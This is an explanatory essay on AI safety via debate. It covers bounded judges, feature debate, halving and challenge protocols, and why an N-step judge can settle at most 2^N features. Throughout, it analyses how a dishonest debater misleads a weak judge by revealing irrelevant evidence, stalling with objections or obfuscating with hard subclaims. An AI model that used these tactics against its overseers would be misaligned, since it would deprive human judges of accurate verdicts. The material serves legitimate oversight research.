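# What a bounded judge can settle by debate, and whether iterated amplification reaches further

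## What debate, amplification and a bounded judge are

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that are too hard for the supervisor. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for their answers before a judge, who may be a human or a model trained to judge as a human would. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* because the usual ways of teaching a model fail on tasks that people can neither do nor evaluate. A model can copy people on tasks they can do, and it can learn from their approval on tasks where they can only recognize good work, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. Neither approach helps with a proof thousands of pages long, or with a contract so intricate that no reader can be sure what it commits them to. In a debate, each AI system searches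 for mistakes in the other's answer, and the hope is that they narrow the dispute to a point small enough for the judge to check.

So the judge is the weak party, and the method is useful only if a weak judge can get hard questions right. Computer scientists have proved a good deal about which hard questions such a judge can settle. Their results can look contradictory, mostly because they differ in whether they limit the judge's reading or computing time, and in whether they give the debaters unlimited powers.

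### One debate, from question to verdict

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer (they may state the same one). They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "prefer whoever said the most useful true thing". Each debater learns to maximise its chance of winning. After training, users can take a debater's answer without running the debate.

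Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, and concedes. Neither of them goes through all the beaches, temperatures and prices. If Alice switched from Alaska to Hawaii on her second turn, she would lose, because Bob's answer had already beaten her original one.

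This rule against changing the subject keeps debates short. The full reason for an answer is the game tree, which contains every statement either side could make, every reply to it, and so on. With ten possible statements at each of six turns, the tree contains a million possible debates, and the judge sees one of them. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where even a novice can count the score at the end of a game between two masters and learn something about which opening move was better. How reliable this inference is depends on how good the players are. If Bob had not known about the expedited service, Alice would have won with a worse destination.

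The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. This gives each debater a reason to expose the other's lies. If both were rewarded whenever both appeared honest, they could agree on a consistent set of lies, and the judge has no independent measure of honesty to catch them with. The zero-sum rule also gives the game a single expected result under best play, because every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone) yields the same expected payoff.

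Irving and colleagues argue that best play should favour the truth because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and the method rests on this claim. In their example, the debaters can see a photograph and the judge cannot. Alice says, truthfully, that it shows a cat, and that a certain small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob has claimed that it shows a dog, so he can't admit that the rectangle contains the eye, and he says that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that there should then be more green just above or below the rectangle. Each lie commits Bob to further claims about the surroundings, and Alice has to refute only one of them. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice can reveal to the judge.

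That argument supports the claim in one kind of case, and the paper treats the general claim as something to test. The claim can fail if judges go on believing what they believed beforehand, whatever the debaters tell them. It can also fail if the lie is somewhere in a long argument and Alice, the honest debater, can't find it.

Under the original rules, both debaters choose their answers, so neither has to lie. Theorems and experiments usually fix the sides, so that an honest debater argues for the true answer and a dishonest one for a false answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines success in these terms. Suppose Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. When the true answer is yes, an honest Alice must win with probability at least *c* against every possible Bob. When it is no, no possible Alice may win against an honest Bob with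 probability above *s*. The definition requires *c* to be above one half and *s* below it; if nothing in the debate is random, *c* is 1 and *s* is 0. Any gap between them is enough, because the judge can run the debate several times and take the majority verdict.

### Four limits on the judge, and some on the debaters

The simplest way to bound a judge is to limit how many facts it can consider. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, describe the world as a list of elementary features, each of which the judge could check directly. In every round, each debater reveals the value of one feature. The judge updates its belief about the answer by the rules of probability, without accounting for the fact that the debaters choose what to reveal, and can consider 2N features in all. Here N is the step budget, the number of debate steps the judge can follow, and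 each step is one round. Other authors count steps in different units, which explains some of the apparent disagreement in the literature.

A judge may instead be limited in how much it can read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count only the bits the judge reads, in the question and in the transcript, and put no limit on the transcript's length. Suppose Alice writes out a calculation of a million lines and Bob replies with the number of the line he thinks is wrong. The judge reads only Bob's number, which takes about twenty bits, and the few more bits needed to check that line against the ones it depends on.

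Irving and colleagues model a judge with limited computing time by replacing the human with an algorithm whose number of steps grows only moderately with the size of the question. They also consider a judge who can follow any three consecutive statements of a hundred-statement debate but can't keep the whole debate in mind. In theory this restriction makes little difference, but they suspect that real people restricted in this way would make more mistakes.

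Finally, the judge may depend on human judgment that it can get only by asking people one question at a time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras count these questions, which they call queries.

A human judge has all four limits, and a protocol (a set of rules for the debate) can use little of one limited resource and a lot of another. The judge has to read hardly any of the million-line calculation, but Alice has to write it and Bob has to find the bad line.

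Irving and colleagues assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can search the entire game tree and so always know the best reply. Real models can't do this. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a simple case of the resulting problem, in which one debater breaks an easy question into hard subclaims and the other knows that one of them must be false but can't tell which. Unbounded debaters never have this problem. It therefore matters whether a theorem requires the honest debater to do only what is feasible. In the 2023 protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the honest debater wins with a feasible amount of work, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. However, these protocols cover a narrower class of problems than the original ones, as Li, Xun and colleagues note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026).

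### Polynomial, exponential and four classes of question

Complexity theory sorts questions by how fast the work of answering them grows with their size *n*, roughly the number of characters needed to write the question down. Work is polynomial if it grows like a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*², and exponential if it grows like 2ⁿ. When *n* is 10, *n*² is 100 steps and 2ⁿ is 1,024. When *n* is 50, *n*² is 2,500 steps and 2ⁿ is about 1.1 quadrillion. At one second per step, a judge would need 42 minutes for the 2,500 steps and about 36 million years for the 1.1 quadrillion.

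Four classes recur in the theory of debate, and each contains the one before it.

- P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. Is this number prime?
- NP is the class where a yes has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Can these guests sit at three tables so that no two enemies share one? Finding a seating plan may be hard, but checking a finished plan is easy.
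- PSPACE is the class that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Can the first player force a win in Go, on a board of any given size and with a limit on the number of turns? A computer can try one line of play after another and reuse the same memory for each.
- EXP is the class that a computer can answer in exponential time. Can White force a win in chess on a board of any given size, with no limit on the number of moves?

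Irving and colleagues match these classes to ways of using a judge who can do polynomial work. If the judge answers alone, the method reaches P. If a model proposes an answer and the judge checks it, the method reaches NP. Debates with polynomially many steps and unbounded debaters reach PSPACE, which is the theoretical case for debate.

The size of that gain depends on the conjecture that P and NP differ. Nobody has proved it, though mathematicians have long known that some questions in EXP lie outside P. If P and NP were the same, a polynomial-time judge could work out unaided whatever a debate of any fixed length could show. Few expect this. In November 2026 the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that they differ at 96%, down from 97% before OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis held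 that a standard NP problem about satisfying logical formulas takes exponential time. Calling an NP question "hard" therefore means that nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it, and it is no longer safe to assume that it takes exponential time.

### Human judgment as an oracle

Unlike seating plans and board games, most of what people want from an AI system has no exact rules. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras give the example of a model that drafts a contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. Whether a clause means what the client intended depends on what careful people would decide. Nobody has the code for that decision, so a developer can only show them the clause and ask.

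Theorists represent this with an oracle, which takes a question of fixed length and returns one bit, yes or no, in a single step. It is a function 𝒪: {0,1}ˡ → {0,1}, where *l* is the length of the question in bits. Algorithms may call the oracle but can't look inside it. In the 2023 model both the judge and the debaters may query it. A debater's query represents its own prediction of what people would say, which it learned to make in training and which takes no human time. The judge's query goes to an actual person, so the number of queries the judge makes measures the human labour required. The aim is to keep that number the same for a contract of two hundred pages as for one of two.

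The oracle also rules out two methods from complexity theory that might otherwise make a second debater unnecessary. One lets a single untrusted prover convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The other encodes the solution to an NP problem so that reading three random bits of it is a meaningful check. Both methods need the exact code of the computation, because they turn that code into algebra and test it at points that no ordinary run of the program would visit. A person has no opinion about such points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that both theorems fail once the computation may call a black box. Debate still works, because an opponent can point to one step of a long argument and the judge can settle that step by querying the oracle.

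The line of work that began with the 2023 paper treats human judgment as a black box. Li and colleagues write that all earlier theory of debate does this, which seems too strong. Irving and colleagues choose an algorithm for the judge to suit the problem, and Kovařík and Carey give their judge a complete probability distribution over worlds. In the black-box model, correctness means agreement with the oracle's answer, so a theorem can show that a debate will reproduce extensive human deliberation, but not that the deliberation would be right. The 2023 paper also considers an oracle that answers at random with fixed probabilities for each question, which allows for people who waver but not for people who are consistently wrong.

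### Amplification, and the running example

Amplification is closely related to debate, and Irving and colleagues came upon debate while trying to understand it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes how amplification works. In each amplification step, a human splits a hard question into subquestions, several copies of a model answer them, and the human combines the answers. The model is then trained to reproduce the team's answers on its own, which is called distillation, and the human starts again with copies of the improved model. The two methods can also be combined, because debate is one way to help a judge answer more questions than the judge could alone. In iterated debate, a developer might train a model on the verdicts of one set of debates and use it as the judge of the next.

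We can compare all of these on one question, which is whether K features of the world, W₁ to W_K, are all true. Each feature is either true or false and simple enough for the judge to check directly. Kovařík and Carey write the question as W₁ ∧ … ∧ W_K and offer it as an example of one that is unfair to one side. A debater can prove that the answer is no by showing one false feature, but proving a yes requires showing that all K are true.

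Many arguments have the same form as this simple example. A proof is valid only if every step is, and a contract is safe to sign only if every clause is. Li and colleagues say that a classic strategy in debate is to support a claim with subclaims that must all be correct. For a judge with a step budget of N, how large can K be before the honest debater can no longer win? If there is a limit, does amplification, or debate repeated with a trained judge, raise it?

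## The conjunction question, argued by listing evidence or by challenging claims

In Kovařík and Carey's model, the honest debater can be sure of proving a conjunction of K features in N rounds only if K is no larger than N. A judge who can follow ten rounds can establish ten features but not eleven. But the model only lets debaters reveal features. If they may also challenge each other's claims, the judge can settle a conjunction of a million features in about twenty steps.

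### How feature debate works

Kovařík and Carey call their model feature debate. It describes the world by features, each with a value from 0 to 1 (a true-or-false feature is either 0 or 1). A question asks for the value of some function *f* of these features, which is also between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes, 0 means no, and 0.5 means even odds. Both debaters can see the whole world, while the judge knows only how likely each possible world is.

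1. The debaters choose their answers at the same time.
2. A random draw decides who speaks first. They take turns revealing the value of one new feature, until each has revealed N of them.
3. The judge works out the average value of *f* over all the worlds that fit the 2N revealed features, giving more weight to likelier worlds. This average, *b*, is the judge's final belief.
4. Each debater's reward depends on whose answer is closer to *b*. If the answers are *a*₁ and *a*₂, the first debater receives |*b* − *a*₂| − |*b* − *a*₁|, and the second loses the same amount.

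Suppose Alice answers 1, Bob answers 0, and the judge ends at 0.3. Alice's answer is 0.7 away and Bob's is 0.3 away, so Alice loses 0.4 and Bob gains 0.4.

Debaters in this model don't lie about features, because the opponent could point out a misstated value and the judge could check it. A debater can mislead the judge only by choosing which true facts to reveal.

The debater who gave the higher answer wants the final belief to be high, and the other wants it to be low. Each therefore picks features that push the belief in their own direction, and the one who speaks last may have an advantage. Kovařík and Carey work out the final belief when the debater pushing down speaks last and when the debater pushing up does. They prove that the best answers are exactly the numbers between these two beliefs, inclusive. So under best play, the error can be as large as the distance from the truth to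 the farther of the two beliefs.

This leads to two results about the length of a debate. If *f* depends on at most N features, best play gives the true answer in every world (Proposition 9), because either debater can reveal all the relevant features whatever the other does. This guarantee fails as soon as *f* depends on N + 1 features (Proposition 10). The error can then be 1, the largest possible, in the worst world, and 1/2 on average over all worlds. The proof of the worst-case error uses a conjunction.

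### The conjunction with evidence alone

Let each of the K features be true or false by the toss of a fair coin, and take a world where all K happen to be true. The honest debater answers yes and reveals one of the K features in each round. The dishonest debater answers no. He has no false feature to show, and revealing a true one would help her, so he spends his turns on features that have nothing to do with the question. After N rounds, the judge has seen N of the K features and knows nothing about the other K − N. Each of those is true with probability 1/2, so the judge's belief that all K are true is

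*b* = (1/2)^(K−N) = 2^−(K−N).

If K = N + 1, the belief is 1/2, which is equally far from yes and no, so chance decides the winner. If K = N + 10, the belief is 1/1,024, and the honest debater loses by almost the largest possible margin.

Suppose N is 10 and K is 20. The judge has the patience to consider 20 features, and the question depends on exactly 20. If both debaters revealed relevant features, the judge would know the answer. The dishonest debater wins by revealing irrelevant features, which take up half of the judge's attention.

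He could not do this if he were arguing for yes, because an honest opponent would reveal a false feature in her first turn.

With fair coins, the error at K = N + 1 is only 1/2, which is less than Proposition 10 promises. To get an error of 1, Kovařík and Carey let each feature take any value between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, and ask whether all K features are exactly 1. An unseen feature has zero chance of being exactly 1, so a single missing feature keeps the judge's belief at 0, even when every feature is 1 and the true answer is yes. The proof doesn't depend on this sharp cut-off, because the question could instead ask for the product of the features, each raised to a high power. If the power is 99, one missing feature limits the judge's belief to 1/100.

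The judge in these examples overlooks an obvious clue. In the version with 20 features, the dishonest debater has ten chances to reveal a false feature, which would win him the debate at once, and he never does. A judge who considered the debater's motives would conclude that there is no false feature and answer yes. Kovařík and Carey rule out this inference by assuming that the judge ignores how the debaters choose which features to reveal.

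Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, show how much a judge can learn from the evidence debaters select. In their example, a politician wants to know whether minimum-wage increases have more often coincided with higher or lower productivity. Two economists argue opposite sides, and each must submit four historical cases, which the politician checks. One side has 32 supporting cases and the other has 8. Both can easily find four, so the politician learns nothing from the fact that they did.

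But the politician can announce in advance a random ranking of every possible set of four cases, and side with whoever submits the higher-ranked set. Although the ranking has nothing to do with economics, it favours the economist with more evidence, who can choose from 35,960 sets while the opponent can choose from only 70. If each submits their highest-ranked set, the wrong economist wins about once in 500 debates. So some of the pessimism in Proposition 10 comes from the judge's naivety. But designing a good rule can be hard. Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether any rule would always pick the right side is NP-complete, as hard as any problem in NP.

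### Questions that are worse, and questions that are easier

The conjunction is a problem for debate only in the one world where all K features are true. For the average-case half of Proposition 10, Kovařík and Carey needed a question on which debate fails in every world. They used XOR, which asks whether an odd number of the K features are true. If the features are fair coin flips, the judge's belief stays at 1/2 until the last feature is known, because that feature is equally likely to change the answer or leave it unchanged. If K is larger than N, either debater can keep the last feature hidden, so the best answer for both is 1/2, although the truth is always 0 or 1.

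XOR can also make a judge swing between confident beliefs. Suppose there are ten features, the judge thinks each has only a 1% chance of being true, and in fact all ten are. At first the judge gives a 9% chance that the number of true features is odd. After a debater reveals one true feature, the judge expects no more of them, and that probability jumps to 92%. It falls to 7% after the second and rises to 93% after the third, so the debater who speaks last has a large advantage.

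Kovařík and Carey suggest using this advantage as a warning sign. If reversing the order of speakers changes the rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. Nobody needs to know the true answer to run this test, but it would miss the conjunction, where the judge ends up at 2^−(K−N) whoever speaks last.

A dishonest debater can also stall by raising problems that take time to answer. Suppose the debate is about whether a used car is sound. The honest debater has addressed concerns about the engine and the brakes, and her opponent then reveals that the manufacturer recalled the model. A garage has already done the repair, but the judge assumes the car is unsound until she shows this. Kovařík and Carey model this by adding an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix to the question. At first, the pair doesn't change the judge's belief. When the dishonest debater reveals the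 problem, the belief falls to 0 and stays there until the honest debater reveals the fix.

An objection may also take longer to answer than to raise. Suppose the honest debater has ten turns and needs five of them for her own case, and each objection takes two turns to answer. She can answer two objections, but she loses if there is a third because she has only one turn left.

Debates go much better when the features are independent pieces of evidence about a single unknown fact. This is roughly how people treat a list of pros and cons. Each piece multiplies the judge's odds by some factor, whatever else the judge has heard. If we take logarithms, the factors add up:

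final log-odds = starting log-odds + evidence for − evidence against.

Each debater should present the N strongest pieces of evidence for their own side, and the order of speaking makes no difference. The judge can estimate how far off the verdict might be, because the evidence each side leaves out is no stronger than the weakest piece it has shown. Suppose the odds stand at 20 to 1, ten pieces of evidence remain, and each side's weakest piece so far changes the odds by a factor of at most 1.1. Even if all ten favour the losing side, they can divide the odds by only about 2.6, which leaves them near 8 to 1. The estimate is much less useful if hundreds of weak pieces remain.

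Kovařík and Carey prove another favourable result for questions in which each feature matters at most half as much as the one before. Here each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature. If the answer can vary by at most 1 in total, the error after N rounds is at most 1/2^√N, with the square root rounded down. For 100 rounds this is about 0.001. The result doesn't help with a conjunction, because the last feature can overturn the answer as easily as the first.

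### Challenging a claim instead of adding evidence

When Kovařík presented the paper on an online forum in December 2019, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah liked the favourable cases but was not convinced by the failures. He objected that debaters in feature debate can't split a question into smaller ones or challenge each other to answer a new question, two abilities that make debate powerful.

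Shah thought that these omissions shrink what debate can settle from PSPACE to P, if the judge can do only polynomial work. In feature debate, the judge learns only from the 2N revealed values. In debate as its inventors described it, the judge can also rely on the parts of the game tree that nobody visited, because each debater could have gone there and chose not to.

Kovařík and Carey had noted the omission. They called high-level claims, like the one about the cat's eye in the photograph debate, critical to debate's success, and suggested modelling them with a network of linked probabilities. Shah suspected that the judge in such a model would still learn only from the evidence presented. He preferred a model in which a debater can pick any question from an agreed range, make a claim about it, and challenge the opponent to do the same.

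He then showed how this would settle the conjunction, in two ways.

The quicker way is to ask for the false feature. Suppose all K features are true, but the dishonest debater says at least one is false. The honest debater asks which one. If the dishonest debater refuses to name one, he has nothing to support his claim. If he names one, the honest debater disagrees, the judge checks that feature and finds it true, and the dishonest debater loses. The judge checks at most one feature, however large K is.

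Shah conceded that this might count as cheating, since "is there a false feature, and which?" is arguably more complex than the original question. His other method uses only questions of the original kind. Suppose K is 1,000,000, every feature is true, and the dishonest debater again answers no.

1. The honest debater asks him whether features 1 to 500,000 are all true, and whether features 500,001 to 1,000,000 are all true.
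2. He can't say yes to both, because that would contradict his own answer. He has to say that one of the halves contains a false feature.
3. The debate moves to that half, and she asks the same about its two halves, which have 250,000 features each.
4. They continue in this way. After ten halvings, at most 977 features remain in dispute, and after twenty only one remains.
5. He has to say that this last feature is false. The judge checks it and finds that it is true.

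The same method works if a feature is false and the dishonest debater answers yes. He then has to claim that every feature in both halves is true, and the honest debater picks the half with the false feature. Twenty halvings are enough for a million features because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Under the rules of feature debate, the honest debater would have needed a million rounds to be sure of winning.

For a conjunction, the two methods are more similar than they seem. When the dishonest debater chooses the left or right half twenty times, he is in effect giving the number of one feature in binary, which he could have stated all at once. Giving that number counts as one step if the judge's limit is on statements, or twenty if it is on bits.

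The judge has still seen only one feature out of a million. The updating rule of feature debate would raise the probability that all are true only from 2^−1,000,000 to 2^−999,999. But the judge can answer yes with confidence, because the dishonest debater could choose any feature and would have chosen a false one if he could. The judge in feature debate ignores this clue, which is reliable only if the dishonest debater knows the features and is trying to win.

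### Halving an XOR question

Halving the list of features helps with XOR, but asking for a false feature doesn't, because no single feature can show whether the number of true features is odd. If eight features have the values 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, four are true, so the honest debater says the number is even and the dishonest debater says it is odd.

She asks him about each half. The first four features contain three true ones and the last four contain one, so both counts are odd. He can't say this, because two odd counts make an even total, which contradicts his claim. He has to misstate one half, so he says that the last four contain an even number of true features. Within those four, features 5 and 6 contain no true ones and features 7 and 8 contain one. To keep his count for the four even, he says that features 7 and 8 contain an even number too. He then has to misstate one of those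 two, and he says that feature 7 is false. He loses after three halvings, when the judge checks feature 7 and finds that it is true.

A debater who makes a false claim about the whole must also make a false claim about at least one part, so the honest debater can trace the error to a single feature. This works only if the judge can see how the parts combine. Shah acknowledged that some functions don't split this neatly, and that the judge might remain at 1/2 for those.

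He would deal with stalling in a similar way. The honest debater claims that every problem has a fix and challenges her opponent to name one that doesn't, rather than answering each problem as it comes up. If her opponent names one, she has to reveal only the fix for that problem. If the fix has many parts, she can challenge him to name the missing part.

### General versions, and what happened in practice

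Brown-Cohen and colleagues later proved results that generalise both methods. They describe a question as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations (gates) that each combine two inputs.

In their version of halving, the debaters start from the final output and work backwards. At each gate, one of them points to the input that supports their side, until they reach a single feature. The judge reads at most d + 1 bits, where d is the depth of the circuit. A conjunction of a million features, arranged as a balanced tree, has a depth of 20, so 21 bits are enough.

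Their version of the challenge works like the million-line calculation, with gates instead of lines. The judge reads at most log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

The difference between the two is small for a balanced tree, but it can be much larger for other circuits. Suppose a circuit computes XOR by adding one feature at a time and tracking whether the total so far is odd or even. It is a chain almost a million gates deep. If the debaters worked backwards one gate at a time, the judge might have to read nearly a million bits, whereas pointing to the wrong gate still takes about 23 bits.

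Barnes and Christiano, in *Writeup* (2020), explain why real debates needed rules of this kind. When debaters argued in free text, the dishonest one could often avoid precise answers and steer away from the weak parts of the argument. Barnes and Christiano therefore tried formats in which the debaters pick one claim and spend the next round on it alone. The judge decides the whole debate by who won the last round, which should by then be about something very narrow.

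Debaters who are allowed to reply to each other may not use their replies well. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared ordinary debate with a version in which the judge read speeches from both sides but neither side saw the other's. Judges were right 77% of the time with ordinary debate and 75% of the time without replies. Either the models weren't really refuting each other, or the judge gained little from reading the refutations. The result is weak evidence about current models, since it comes from 2024 ones, but it shows that a debate can allow challenges and still work mostly like feature debate, with the judge learning from the evidence each side presents.

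### How to measure whether a debate helped

Shah also disagreed with how Kovařík and Carey define success. They measure how far the winning answer is from the truth, whereas Shah would ask whether the debate moved the judge's belief closer to the truth.

This changes the verdict on some of their examples. With 20 fair-coin features and ten rounds, the judge starts by assigning a probability of about one in a million to all of them being true, and ends at one in 1,024. The final belief is still badly wrong, but the debate moves it in the right direction. With XOR, the judge starts and ends at 1/2, so the debate neither helps nor harms. Shah thought this acceptable, as long as debate doesn't mislead people about the questions it can't settle. Ideally the debaters would say that the debate is too short to give evidence either way.

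Successful stalling looks bad by either measure. If the honest debater runs out of turns before she can reveal a fix, the judge ends with a belief of 0 when the truth is 1, and holding no debate would have been better.

The conjunction debate would rarely fail this way, because twenty fair coins all come up true only about one time in a million. In nearly all other worlds, the honest debater argues for no and wins in one turn, so the debate's average error is less than one in a million. Shah made a similar point about the swinging XOR judge, arguing that a sensible judge ought to be surprised by a very surprising world. Kovařík replied that a judge with wrong expectations could be surprised repeatedly in an ordinary world. Shah answered that every alignment method has to assume that the information people supply is correct to some degree.

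I think the rarity of all-true worlds is a weaker defence than it seems, because it depends on the coins being fair.

Most clauses in a real contract are sound. Suppose each of 100 clauses has a 99% chance of being sound, and the debate lasts 30 rounds. All 100 clauses are sound in 37% of such contracts. In those cases the honest debater shows the judge 30 sound clauses, and the judge's belief that the whole contract is sound rises from 37% to 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49%. By Shah's measure the debate has helped. But the judge's belief is still slightly closer to no than to yes, so the dishonest debater, who argues for no, wins. In the other 63% of contracts, the debater arguing for no is honest and wins by revealing a bad clause. The debater arguing for no therefore wins whether or not the contract is sound.

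Kovařík, writing as VojtaKovarik, explained that he chose the absolute measure with a particular kind of person in mind. This person starts out unsure and would not act on their first impression, but the debate convinces them completely and they act on the result. They need the final answer to be right, and a small improvement on a bad guess is not much use to them. Kovařík accepted that Shah's measure is also valid and thought the choice should depend on the application.

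The two measures can rank the same results differently, as a recent experiment shows. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges which of two statements about a scientific or technological development was true, before and after reading a debate. About half of the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Human judges improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6% after a debate, but did not improve when a single adviser argued for one answer (51.3% before and 48.8% after). GPT-5.2, judging without an assigned prior belief, improved from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate. Debate therefore helped the humans about three times as much as GPT-5.2 by Shah's measure, but the humans did far worse by the absolute measure, because they were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

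### What challenges may leave unsolved

Kovařík agreed that his examples disappear once debaters can challenge each other. He said he and Carey had meant them as simple illustrations of problems they expected in debates generally, not as a claim that these particular questions would always cause trouble. Other protocols might have the same problems with different questions.

In particular, he expected every combination of judge and protocol to have some maximum "inferential distance" that a debater can bridge. If the truth needed more supporting argument than that, the honest debater would lose, however good the rules were. He couldn't say what such a question would look like without a specific protocol to examine. Shah broadly agreed. He had already noted that halving fails once K is larger than 2^N, and he suggested repeated debate as a way to go further.

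Kovařík also pointed out that an honest debater in this position needs a way to say that the truth is too hard to explain in the time available. The judge would have to believe her when this is true but reject the same excuse from a dishonest debater who has no good argument.

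## How many features a bounded judge can settle

A judge who can follow N yes-or-no steps can settle a conjunction of up to 2^N features by halving the set at each step. No other debate rules would let the judge settle more, unless the features have some structure the debaters can use.

The game tree explains this limit, and it also explains why debate reaches PSPACE. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

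### Working out who wins

Suppose a town wants to know whether it can place a fire station so that an engine can reach every house within ten minutes. Alice says yes and Bob says no. Alice names a site, Bob names a house, and Alice gives a route between them. The judge adds up the driving times along that one route, and Alice wins if the total is ten minutes or less.

With 100 sites, 1,000 houses and 50 routes for each pair, there are five million possible debates. We can find out who wins under best play by working backwards from the last turn. For a given site and house, Alice wins if at least one route is fast enough. For a given site, she wins only if every house has such a route, because otherwise Bob will pick a house without one. She wins the debate if at least one site meets this condition, so she can force a win exactly when the true answer is yes.

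In logical notation, the answer is yes if

∃ site ∀ house ∃ route: H(site, house, route) = 1.

Here ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", and H is the judge's check, which gives 1 if Alice wins. Alice's turns become ∃ because she needs only one good move, and Bob's become ∀ because she needs an answer to each of his moves.

Irving and colleagues write the classes P, NP and PSPACE in this notation, with H as any polynomial-time check. P is H(q), where q is the question, and NP is ∃x H(q, x). A reply from Bob gives ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), and each further turn moves up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. Debate reaches PSPACE when the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question.

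### Why polynomially long debates settle exactly PSPACE

This theorem is much older than AI safety. Irving and colleagues state only the half they need, that every PSPACE question has a polynomial-time judge under whom best play gives the right answer. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* gives the full "if and only if" version and credits it to Chandra and Stockmeyer (1976). Li and colleagues also trace the idea to Chandra's work on alternating Turing machines, which are theoretical computers whose choices alternate between "there is" and "for every".

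Debate reaches no further than PSPACE, which limits a computer's memory but not its time, because a computer with limited memory can work out the winner by trying every possible debate. In the fire station example, it tries the first site, house and route, then the second route with the same site and house, and so on. It stores only one site, one house and one route at a time, plus a note of the results so far. A debate of 100 statements with 100 bits each can go 2^10,000 ways, so the search would never finish in practice, but the computer would need only about 10,000 bits to keep its place, plus whatever memory the judge's check takes.

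The other half of the proof starts from a computer with limited memory and turns its calculation into a debate. Take a computer whose entire memory, including its place in the program, is 1,000 bits. Alice says that its program will finish with the answer yes. The memory can be in at most 2^1,000 different states. If the program ran for longer than that, it would return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever, so a program that finishes at all does so within 2^1,000 steps. (If it finishes early, we can treat it as staying in its final state.) The debate then goes like this:

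1. Alice writes down the 1,000 bits that she says are in memory halfway through.
2. Bob says which half of the calculation he disputes.
3. Alice writes down the state halfway through the disputed half, and Bob again chooses a half.
4. After 1,000 rounds they disagree about a single step, and the judge checks it against the program.

If Alice is right, she gives the true state each time and Bob has nothing false to dispute. If she is wrong, at least one half is false whatever state she writes down, and Bob chooses a false half. The debate takes 1,000 rounds of about 1,000 bits each, or about a million bits, to settle a calculation of up to 10³⁰¹ steps. In general, a debate over a calculation that uses S bits of memory takes about S² bits.

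Irving and colleagues describe the same game for simulating a physical process. They note that it works only if the process is deterministic, because otherwise there would be no single correct halfway state for Alice to give. They also apply the idea to ordinary arguments that seem too long to shorten because each step depends on the one before. A debater can state the conclusion of the first half and let the opponent choose which half to discuss.

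Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P. A proof that P and NP differ would be enough, but the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes that he doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime, "by man or machine" (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity blog, 3 December 2026).

The upper limit, however, is certain. By the space hierarchy theorem, a computer with substantially more memory can always answer some questions that it couldn't answer before, so some questions lie outside PSPACE. The proof constructs one using a program D, which reads the text of another program, *n* bits long. D runs that program on the program's own text, using up to 2ⁿ bits of memory, and then gives the opposite answer. (A step counter stops any program that would run forever.) A program that needs only polynomial memory will fit in this space if its text is long enough, and anyone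 can lengthen a text with comments. D therefore gives a different answer from every such program on at least one input, so no program with polynomial memory can do what D does.

Polynomially long debates can settle only questions in PSPACE, so they can't settle all of D's questions either. If Alice tried the halving game on one of D's calculations, she would have to write down a memory state of 2ⁿ bits in her first turn.

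Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, and they don't expect trainable models to solve everything in PSPACE. They take the theorem to mean that a weak judge need not limit a strong model.

### Why more than 2^N features are too many

A polynomial-time judge may follow a very long debate. Suppose instead that the judge can follow only N steps, and that in each step a debater chooses between two options. There are then 2^N possible debates. At the end of each debate, the judge checks one feature and names a winner, so the judge checks at most 2^N different features over all possible debates.

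Let N be 10 and K be 1,025. There are 1,024 possible debates, so there is at least one feature that the judge doesn't check in any of them. Suppose it is feature 700, and consider two worlds. In the first, all the features are true and the answer is yes, while in the second, only feature 700 is false and the answer is no. Each debate ends the same way in both worlds, because the judge checks the same features and finds the same values. Best play therefore produces the same winner in both worlds, so the wrong side wins in one of them.

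In the world where feature 700 is false, the honest debater knows this but can't use it to win without the judge checking that feature. If he could, a dishonest debater could win the same way in the world where all the features are true. The argument holds for any order of speaking and any method of reaching a verdict, even if the judge thinks carefully about the debaters' motives, which the judge in feature debate does not do.

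The limit still applies if the dishonest debater is asked to name the false feature, because naming one of K features takes log₂ K bits. Ten bits are enough to distinguish 1,024 features, so with 1,025 the debater needs an eleventh bit.

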